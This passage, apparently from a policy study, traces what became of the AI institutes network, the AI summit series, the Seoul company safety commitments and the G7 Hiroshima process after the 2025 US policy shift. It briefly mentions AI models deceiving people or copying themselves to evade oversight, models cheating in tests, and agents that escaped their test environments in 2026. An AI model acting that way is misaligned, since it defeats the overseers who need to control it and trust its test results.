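The document covers only capability tests that a computer can score. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators usually start with them, and they plan to cover agents next. But a government would need most of what the document omits to know whether a model was dangerous.

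### What the United States still contributes

The Americans no longer lead the network or join its tests, but they still have considerable influence over what it writes. The best-practice document builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on automated evaluation, and refers readers to that guidance for detail in nearly every section. It also draws on a NIST paper about models that cheat in tests and a joint British and American paper on analysing evaluation logs. However, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists essays for the Seoul meeting from Singapore, Canada and France, but none from the United States. The Canadian essay, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also mentions one from the EU, but no American one.

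Taking part in this way required little extra work from CAISI, which had to write the draft anyway for its domestic work and reached nine other members through the network. It also suits CAISI's instructions to ensure American dominance of AI standards. A realist would expect the United States to keep up the part of the network that spreads American methods and drop the part that takes staff time, which is roughly what happened.

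### What the later texts dropped

The 2024 mission statement uses the word "safety" fifteen times, excluding its title. In the December 2025 British announcement and the February 2026 points of agreement, the word appears only in the network's former name. This count proves little by itself, because a founding declaration naturally covers purposes more fully than a press release or a technical guide, but some of the omissions are more specific.

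In 2024 the members said they would "suggest solutions" to the risks of AI "in order to minimize harm". The later texts are about measuring AI and have hardly anything on making it safer. In San Francisco the members had also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as reproducibility. By February 2026 they treated it as an open question whether evaluators should even use "risk models", which are accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. That question would have been odd at the launch of a network of safety institutes, though there is a fair point behind it, since many useful tests have nothing to do with risk.

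The promise of shared approaches to interpreting tests is also gone, and the best-practice document expressly excludes interpretation. The promise to include countries at every level of development survives mainly as advice to test models in different languages and cultures. The new texts put trust and adoption first, arguing that businesses and governments will use AI more readily if they can believe the test results.

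Nobody has published an account of how the members negotiated the new name, so the reason for it has to be inferred. Singapore, South Korea and Canada kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes, and Australia was about to adopt it. The United States and Britain had dropped the word, and they also had the best access to advanced models. The most likely explanation is that the others accepted a neutral name to keep the United States in the network, and that Britain was happy to arrange this because it had already made the same change to its own institute's name.

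### The six measures

| Measure | UK institute | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | open under a second name | meets under a second name |
| Membership | leading American developers still work with it | all ten founders, but the United States no longer leads |
| Resources | large and growing | relies on its members' staff and money |
| Mandate | lost social harms, kept catastrophic risks | moved from safety to measurement |
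| Output | tests before release, research grants, technical guides | two joint tests in 2025, then written guidance |
| Influence | developers report flaws that it found | no clear case yet |

The UK institute has persisted by any reasonable standard. Its main tasks continued, and its mandate narrowed without changing direction. But it is a poor test of Keohane's theory, because the United States never funded it and the British government remained interested in it.

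The network is a better test, and the result is mixed. Its members, founding text, organisers and agenda can stand in for the staff and budget of an office, and of those four only the membership is intact. Britain has replaced the United States as organiser, nobody quotes the mission statement any more, and the agenda has shrunk to what all ten governments can accept. This is conversion, though milder than in the American office, because evaluators still need common methods whatever they are testing for. It was also slower, coming ten months after Vance's speech, whereas Lutnick rewrote the American mandate less than five months after Trump's return.

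Influence is the hardest measure to judge for the network. Its guidance is voluntary and was only a few months old in December 2026. A company or regulator may still adopt it. The EU is the most promising candidate because its code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

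## What became of the AI summit series?

The summit series continued after the policy shift of 2025 and grew, but by 2026 the main text no longer covered its original subject. Britain opened the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a closed meeting about the risks of the most capable models. India admitted 300,000 people to the fourth summit, in Delhi in February 2026. Brookings calls that summit more of a trade show than a policy conference. Switzerland is preparing the fifth for June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host another in 2028.

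| Summit | What the host mainly wanted | Who signed the main text | Severe risks in that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | agreement that frontier AI is dangerous | 28 countries, including the United States and China | the central subject |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | promises from companies, and room for innovation and inclusion | ten countries and the EU, without China | one subject of several |
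| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | practical projects and wider access to AI | about 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | little |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | access for poorer countries, and investment | 90 countries and two organisations | none |

Published counts of signatories to the Delhi declaration vary because governments kept signing after the summit closed. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February. Three days later the total was 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names. The longest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92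 entries: 90 countries, the European Union, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia seems to have joined last.

### An agenda that moved before Trump returned

The summits' change of subject began before the new American policy, so the policy did not cause it. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, which Britain co-chaired, leaders put innovation and inclusion alongside safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists the United States, then under Biden, as a signatory.

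France had also chosen its title by then. In a statement on the last day of the Seoul summit, the UK government (2024) referred to the upcoming "France AI Action Summit". France had therefore dropped the word "safety" from the name more than five months before Trump won the election.

The Seoul summit kept the subject of the first summit, at Bletchley, and added others. Ministers in Seoul recognised that a frontier model might be able "to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself, and promised to work with companies on safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly describes the series as moving from existential risk at Bletchley, through a gradual broadening in Seoul and Paris, to the real-world impact of AI in Delhi.

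The growing number of countries invited probably explains much of the summits' turn towards adoption. Brookings attributes the turn to the many countries that want a share of AI and fear that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut them out. Few of the 90 countries that signed in Delhi have a company able to build a frontier model, so for most of them a summit on frontier risks would have been about other countries' companies.

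American policy may still have affected how far the change went. Unlike Trump's officials, Biden's would have had a reason to defend at least a paragraph on severe risks, because they had created the US institute and launched the network.

### From a refusal in Paris to a signature in Delhi

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that China signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not sign the one in Seoul, and signed again in Paris. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused to sign in Paris. Both countries signed in Delhi.

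Kratsios's speech in Delhi showed that the United States was no less hostile to international rules than before. The summit text had changed more than American policy had. In Paris, governments had called for inclusive and sustainable AI and reaffirmed their support for two United Nations projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. The Delhi text mentions neither project. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) treats the omission as a symptom of scattered efforts at AI governance. The omission also suited the Americans, since Kratsios objected to the UN dialogue.

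The wording suited Washington in other ways. The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety" or "risk". The signatories will work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". Under "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They use the phrase "take note" six times, for items such as a charter on access to AI resources and a playbook on infrastructure. In diplomatic usage, that phrase does not commit a government to anything.

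Negotiators may have weakened the text until signing it committed countries to nothing, but if so, they had finished before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February that EU officials circulated, differs from the final version only in small wording corrections. Fortune (2026) reports that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, when most people had expected it on Friday. The content did not change during the delay. Because the draft was already a revision, an earlier version may have contained stronger language, but India could equally have started with a mild text to get as many signatures as possible.

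Signing the Delhi declaration committed governments to very little. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel, and a text acceptable to all four is unlikely to restrain any of them. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but its signatories conceded that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Critics could quote that concession to a government that later ignored the danger, whereas the Delhi declaration contains nothing comparable.

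Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Yet it signed the Delhi statement, which has less substance on both subjects. A wish to stay close to Washington, which probably influenced the renaming of the UK institute, fits both decisions better than Britain's stated reasons do.

DFRLab regrets that the declaration has no enforceable safety standards, but notes in India's defence that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding rules either. Governments used them to announce practical measures, such as the UK institute at Bletchley and philanthropic funding in Paris. In Delhi the practical results were mostly commercial, with investment pledges of about $250 billion. This is a reasonable defence of India as a host, but it also implies that the declaration itself did not matter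 much.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The most concrete result of the series was an agreement by sixteen AI developers in May 2024 to each publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists additions as late as 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

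No summit host took on the job of checking who had complied. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, kept the count instead. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the position in December 2025:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
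| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on the company's own devices. Ten of the original sixteen companies had done what they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had. Mistral (France), Inflection (United States) and the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) had not either.

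It is difficult to say how many of the twelve frameworks exist because of the Seoul summit. At most nine do, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before it. The timing is some evidence that the deadline mattered. More than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so those announcements came in the last weeks before the Paris summit or after it.

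The documents also vary a good deal in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve set thresholds based on what a model can do. The other three companies did not necessarily break their commitments, because the Seoul text allowed them to define thresholds in other ways. Only six of the documents, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, include conditions for halting both development and deployment.

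*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

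More worryingly, they also found that some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The companies had promised in Seoul to explain any change of approach publicly, so these revisions seem to break that agreement as well as lower the standard. Several companies also measure risk relative to what competitors have released, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

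Companies kept their voluntary promises unevenly even before the policy shift, when the American government still supported such promises. Eight of the sixteen companies had agreed at Bletchley to deepen access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

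The company commitments made in Delhi did not follow up those from Seoul. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that, under the first commitment, companies will use anonymised data on how people use AI to help governments judge its effects on jobs and skills. The second concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with four Indian firms. All five foreign companies had also signed in Seoul, so India could have asked them in Delhi about their earlier promises.

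The language commitment is still worth having. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it, but note that it is not binding. It is somewhat relevant to safety, because the network's joint tests found that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though it does not affect whether a company will stop when a model becomes too dangerous.

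Legislators did more than the later summits to keep the frameworks in use. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that now refer to these frameworks. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. These rules may have led some companies missing from METR's list to publish frameworks since December 2025. The Seoul summit deserves part of the credit, because it was probably easier for legislators to regulate a practice that twenty companies had already publicly agreed to.

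### The International AI Safety Report

A scientific survey that has accompanied the summits since Seoul still covers severe risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the group of experts who write it. The survey summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work.

Bengio's team released an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris. They added two shorter updates that autumn because the field changes too quickly for a yearly report to stay current. The November update covers safeguards and risk management. It includes the count of company frameworks and cites earlier research that found companies had kept their promises best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. The second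 full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, and Bengio presented it in Delhi.

Brookings describes the new edition as notably concrete about testing and mitigation, and frank about immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence. It covers AI agents, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a certain precaution if its model has a certain ability. Governments left these subjects out of the declaration at the same summit.

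The British government released the 2026 edition and clearly supports it, but the extent of other governments' support is less clear. International experts advised on the text, but a government can let its experts take part without accepting their conclusions. This lack of formal commitment probably helps the report survive, because nobody has to negotiate its findings into a declaration and a government that dislikes them can ignore them without withdrawing. The drawback is that governments can just as easily ignore correct findings.

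### How the series continues without a secretariat

The series continues because each time a government volunteers to go next and works with the current host on the handover.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the summits at Bletchley and in Paris. At the Paris summit, where the American vice president attacked the old agenda, Rösti said that Switzerland wanted to host a future one. In June 2025 the Swiss government announced that it intended to host and told its officials to work with India (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It had secured the money by January 2026 but left the final decision to the Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). There, President Guy Parmelin confirmed Geneva as the next venue. Swissinfo (2026) reports that he also looked forward to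 working with the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

Governments benefit considerably from hosting a summit. The Swiss government wanted to influence the debate on AI, promote respect for international law, and strengthen the country's reputation for research. Rösti was more direct in September 2026. In Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he describes the main aim as showing that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, and says the Swiss may be a little proud to follow Britain, France and India. India's government also took full advantage of hosting. Its magazine New India Samachar (2026) announced that "the world" had adopted the Delhi declaration, and celebrated a Guinness World Record for 250,946 people who pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

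The cost is small by comparison. The main event in Geneva will cost around 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government first expected existing budgets and sponsors to cover the cost, and it has promised that sponsors will have no say over the agenda.

This arrangement keeps the summits going but does little to ensure that one summit follows up on the commitments made at the last. Each host chooses a theme that suits it and has little to gain from enforcing promises made to another host. The deadline companies accepted in Seoul was the Paris summit, but France had no duty to hold them to it.

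The same freedom could bring severe risks back to the agenda. The Geneva summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, is in charge of preparations. "Safe use" is a milder idea than the danger discussed at Bletchley. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the threats Rösti listed in July 2026 were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

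Some Swiss politicians want a more ambitious summit. Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, calls in his column *Parldigi direkt* for Geneva to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion for a more ambitious summit, and he writes that the government, after some hesitation, recommended accepting it. Gianotti would then have to choose, as India avoided doing, between a text with real content on extreme risks and one that governments would sign more readily. The United States might refuse to sign the stronger text, as it refused to sign in Paris.

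### Size and substance

The series looks strongest on existence and membership, two of the six measures of persistence. It has met twice since Trump's return, and the number of countries signing the main text has more than tripled since Bletchley. American attendance has become less senior, however. Vice presidents went to Bletchley and Paris, but the president's science adviser led the delegation in Delhi. Resources have been sufficient, but only for one summit at a time.

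The summit series kept its format and most of its participants, but its mandate changed almost completely. This is conversion, and successive hosts carried it out, beginning before the American election. That timing fits poorly with the realist expectation that an institution changes when its most powerful sponsor does. The series also gives little support to Keohane's argument that states keep institutions because they are difficult to replace, since France, India and Switzerland all had current reasons to hold a summit.

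The summit series has continued to produce declarations, company pledges and new editions of the safety report. Most of its influence still comes from the Seoul summit, through frameworks that companies wrote for the 2025 deadline and that European and Californian rules now cover. The Delhi commitments have had less than ten months to produce anything similar, and they are much less demanding.

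## What became of the G7 and OECD processes on AI?

The G7 has no staff, so it asked the OECD to follow up on the G7 code of conduct for AI. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that members made the request under Italy's presidency, a year after Japan had started the process. This arrangement helps explain why companies were still reporting under the code in late 2026. No summit host made a similar arrangement for the promises AI companies had made in Seoul, or followed up on them itself.

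On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a longer code based on them (G7, 2023). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance" for developers of the most advanced systems and has no penalties. Its eleven actions are meant to be applied in proportion to the risk. Developers should test their systems for dangerous abilities and flaws before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and share information about incidents. They should also publish what a system can and cannot do, protect it from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The other actions cover company policies, research, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Ministers endorsed the wider package that December. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*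 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) describes it as the first of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed.

Governments outside the G7 can support the process through a Friends Group. More than 50 countries and regions had done so by June 2024, according to the news report *G-7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour*. The group has since added developing countries, and it announced an action plan in March 2026. Joining requires almost nothing of a government, so the group's size is better evidence of goodwill than of commitment.

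### How a company reports

The OECD opened its reporting system in February 2025 and launched a simpler version in May 2026. In the new version, a company first states whether it develops models, builds applications on them or only uses them, and can then focus on the questions for that role. The questions cover the code's eleven actions under seven themes. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists these as: identifying risks, managing them and securing information, transparency, internal governance and incidents, the labelling of AI content, research and investment, and wider human interests.

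Several questions now combine a tick-box with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations say they follow a practice and see what each means by it.

When a company submits a report, it confirms that it has the necessary internal approvals, and it must leave out anything confidential. The OECD then publishes the answers in full, under the company's name, without checking them. On its page of reports, the OECD warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. This is much weaker scrutiny than the tests at the American and British institutes.

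The public can read every report, but the most attentive readers are probably the OECD's analysts and other companies. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes feedback from companies that found the exercise useful internally. This is believable, since a company that has to describe its risk management in writing may notice gaps in it. But the comments come from volunteers, and the government that started the process collected them.

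The main analyses come from the OECD itself, which designed the questions and wants more organisations to answer them. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) relays the OECD's finding from the first round that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD based this finding on what the developers had written about themselves. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' safety frameworks low scores, and an outside grader would probably also judge the developers' reports more harshly than the OECD did.

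The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, draws useful detail from reports by 31 organisations that summer. Of these, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those describe specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. That is worrying because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it has access to. Some of the others may assess the whole system without having mentioned it.

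### Who reported, and who did not

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19, which came out in April. By the end of November 2026 there were another 35.

| Country of the organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
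| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Without the French reports, the total for 2026 would be 25, the same as in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the new version launched in Paris. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy has reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7.

Many of the new participants are far from the frontier of AI development. They include the Paris transport operator RATP, a marketplace for freelancers, a legal research service, and a South Korean preparatory school that has reported twice. Governments wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the number of those participating has hardly grown.

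OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google reported in 2025 and is probably the unnamed American organisation on the 2026 list. The Canadian developer Cohere joined in 2026. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never reported, though Meta and xAI have not refused all voluntary transparency, since they published the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.

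Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 have reported again. The nine that had not done so by the end of November include Amazon, SoftBank, the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21. They may still report, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

Organisations that made pledges were more likely to report in the first round than in the second. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that made pledges at the launch. All of them reported that year, though Amazon was six months late. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version of the framework, but only about 20 of them had reported six months later. The French developer Mistral was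 among those that had not.

### Kananaskis

Trump attended the June 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, but left early. The leaders still agreed on a full statement on AI, "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025). Most of it covers the use of AI in government and small businesses, AI's energy needs, and access for poorer countries.

In this statement, the leaders present the Hiroshima process as a way to win customers' trust. They planned to "leverage the outcomes" of the process so that small firms would feel confident about using AI, and to make the OECD's reporting system better known. They also listed the Friends Group among several initiatives for developing countries. *G7 France*, a volume on the Evian summit, describes this as a reaffirmation of the Hiroshima commitments. That description is generous, because the leaders kept the process and found a use for it but did not renew any of the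 code's demands on developers.

The G7 also changed its wording. The purpose of the 2023 code was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". At the 2025 Kananaskis summit, the G7 instead used "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and the older phrase appeared only in the title of a 2024 plan on employment. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier in 2025.

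The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts summit commitments, found 47 on AI at Kananaskis in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024 and six in 2023. It also found that the emphasis had moved away from risk. At the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, during Trump's first term, 21 of the 24 commitments on AI had dealt with risks. In keeping with this shift, G7 ministers met in Montréal that December and issued a blueprint for the adoption of AI by small and medium-sized businesses (G7 2025).

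### Evian

The Hiroshima process received more support from G7 ministers in 2026 than from G7 leaders. On 29 May the digital ministers, including the American representative, acknowledged the process in a declaration from Paris (G7, 2026). They commended its revised reporting system and called it a key platform for aligning different approaches to AI risk more closely. Ten months earlier, the White House had criticised codes of conduct like Hiroshima's in its Action Plan.

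The ministers also praised "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the reporting. This was premature because no new report had come out since December 2025, so the broader engagement consisted mainly of the pledges the OECD had announced that week.

In the declaration, the ministers recognised that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, but did not mention losing control of AI systems. These severe risks nearly match the "demonstrable" ones in the American institute's 2025 mandate. France also planned discussions with the OECD and members of the network of AI institutes on making risk assessments easier to compare.

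According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), the environmental effect of AI was also a sticking point with the United States, and ministers covered only its energy consumption. The copy of the declaration on the University of Toronto's website still has two stray closing brackets in the energy section. Negotiators bracket wording they have not yet agreed on, so these are probably left over from the dispute.

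Less than three weeks later, the leaders met at Evian, in the French Alps, and issued nine statements on separate subjects instead of one long communiqué. Euronews (2026) contrasts this with the chair's summary from Canada's Kananaskis summit the year before, but *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) points out that Kananaskis also produced eight statements alongside the summary.

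None of the three Evian statements where the Hiroshima process would fit most naturally mentions it. In a paragraph on frontier AI in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. The G7's *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026), on development, does not mention AI. In the third, a call to protect children online, the leaders asked for better safety settings on chatbots. The other six statements concern subjects such as cancer, Ebola and drug smuggling. The Hiroshima process is not on Kirton's list of the institutions that leaders named across all nine. The OECD appears six times, tied with the International Energy Agency as the most frequently mentioned outside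 body.

The leaders gave the process modest support at Kananaskis and passed over it at Evian. The format of the summit documents may partly explain this. By Kirton's count, the single communiqué of the 2024 summit ran to 19,795 words, which left plenty of room to endorse earlier work, while the nine Evian statements totalled 9,161. But the Kananaskis documents, which did support the process, were shorter still, at 6,140 words.

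*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) takes a more favourable view of Evian, reporting that leaders unanimously agreed to the sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words come from the call on children, whose stated purpose is to measure effects on minors' safety, and are not a general agreement on testing frontier models.

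### Executives and "trusted partners"

The most important talks on AI at Evian were separate from the summit's statements. The other leaders arrived three days after the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and they knew Washington could withdraw a technology their economies were starting to depend on.

Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing three diplomatic sources, describes a possible remedy that would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models and exempt them from the ban. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to look for a solution, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Stargardter's *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to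 Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he said he expected progress within weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, which removed the immediate reason for the scheme, although the partners still depended on American models.

More than a dozen AI executives joined the leaders on the last day. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) counts this as only the second formal session with business representatives at a G7 summit, after one with internet executives in 2011. Bitter notes that every G7 member had a company at the session and takes this as a sign that the other members want to rely less on the United States.

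In his speech, Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and give impartial analysis of what AI can do and how dangerous it is (quoted in Newsday, 2026). Governments already had a network of institutes working on test methods, and an OECD programme that analysed risks and received reports from his company. He may have wanted something with more authority than either. Neither he nor the leaders treated the Hiroshima process as the place to deal with an emergency over frontier models, which is probably the strongest evidence against its influence.

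### The OECD's own work

The OECD's AI programme is much larger than the reporting system. Its foundation is the AI Principles of 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, fairness and privacy, and be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results. Systems should also be robust, secure and safe, and those who build or run them should be accountable. Five accompanying recommendations to governments cover matters such as research, skills and international cooperation. A month later the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's.

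Members revised the text in May 2024 to take account of generative AI. They added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and that developers should deal with misinformation that AI amplifies. The text also refers to diversity. The United States still adheres to the text, although the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

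The Principles have had some effect on law. OECD members agreed on a new definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU used a very similar one in its AI Act the following year. This was before the policy shift, and nothing the OECD has published on AI since then has had a comparable effect.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) joined this programme in July 2024. It had been a separate body with expert centres in Montreal and Paris. The first Trump administration was slow to support it, and in May 2020 the United States became the last G7 member to join. Michael Kratsios, then Trump's chief technology officer, justified joining as a way to counter China. Nearly six years later, in Delhi, he rejected global governance of AI. After the merger, the combined programme took the partnership's name and was open to countries outside the OECD, such as India. Scholars who count a merger as the end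 of an institution would say that the original partnership ended in 2024, when Biden was still president.

The OECD also tracks harm from AI through an incident monitor, which uses software to search news reports worldwide and group those that describe the same event. An "incident" is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, and a "hazard" is one that could plausibly have led to harm. The method is cheap and covers many countries, but it misses anything that journalists do not report, including most failures inside companies. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for reporting incidents, which would help fill these gaps if governments adopted it.

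The programme has stayed busy. The OECD work plan includes data on computing capacity, studies of AI agents and a policy toolkit for governments outside the partnership. Its staff have also helped to develop a tool for the G7 that shows small firms whether they are ready to use AI. Much of this work would suit any government interested in economic growth, but the programme still covers serious risks. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, from December 2026, discusses the AI agents that escaped from their test environments earlier that year.

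### The tax deal

A dispute over tax shows how the Trump administration responds when the OECD's work costs American companies money. In 2021 more than 130 governments, including Biden's, agreed in talks at the OECD that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed a memorandum saying that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He told the Treasury to prepare measures against countries whose taxes fell unfairly on American firms, and Republicans in Congress drafted a retaliatory tax.

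In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned corporate groups from the main parts of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped its proposed retaliation. The wider set of countries in the OECD talks accepted the arrangement in January 2026. When the administration announced that month which international bodies it would leave, the OECD was not among them.

The United States objected to the minimum tax but stayed in the talks, with good reason, since an exemption needed the other governments' agreement. It got most of what it wanted. The tax survived, but with a large exemption for the United States.

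The AI work has never provoked a similar dispute because it costs American companies so little. A firm can ignore the code without financial penalty. It would be odd for an administration to stay in the OECD during a dispute over billions of dollars in tax and then leave over voluntary principles on AI. Its continued membership is therefore weak evidence of whether it values the AI programme.

### What staff, a treaty and a shared budget do

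Under the OECD's 1960 convention, a member that wants to leave must give a year's notice. Leaving over AI would also mean losing its say on tax, export credits, bribery and many other subjects that governments care about more. Major decisions need the agreement of all members, so the United States can block a new text on AI but cannot repeal the Principles on its own.

Members fund the OECD's core budget mainly in proportion to the size of their economies, and the United States pays the largest share, around a fifth. A government cannot withhold only the part of its contribution that pays for AI work, which partly protects that work. However, the OECD also depends on voluntary contributions for particular projects, and a donor can end those at any time.

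The OECD's permanent staff probably do the most to keep the process going from day to day. They tested the new reporting system with organisations from seven countries, launched it, and wrote up the results within two months of publishing the main group of reports. A G7 presidency lasts only a year, after which its officials move on to other work. Other international organisations with large staffs have also tended to survive.

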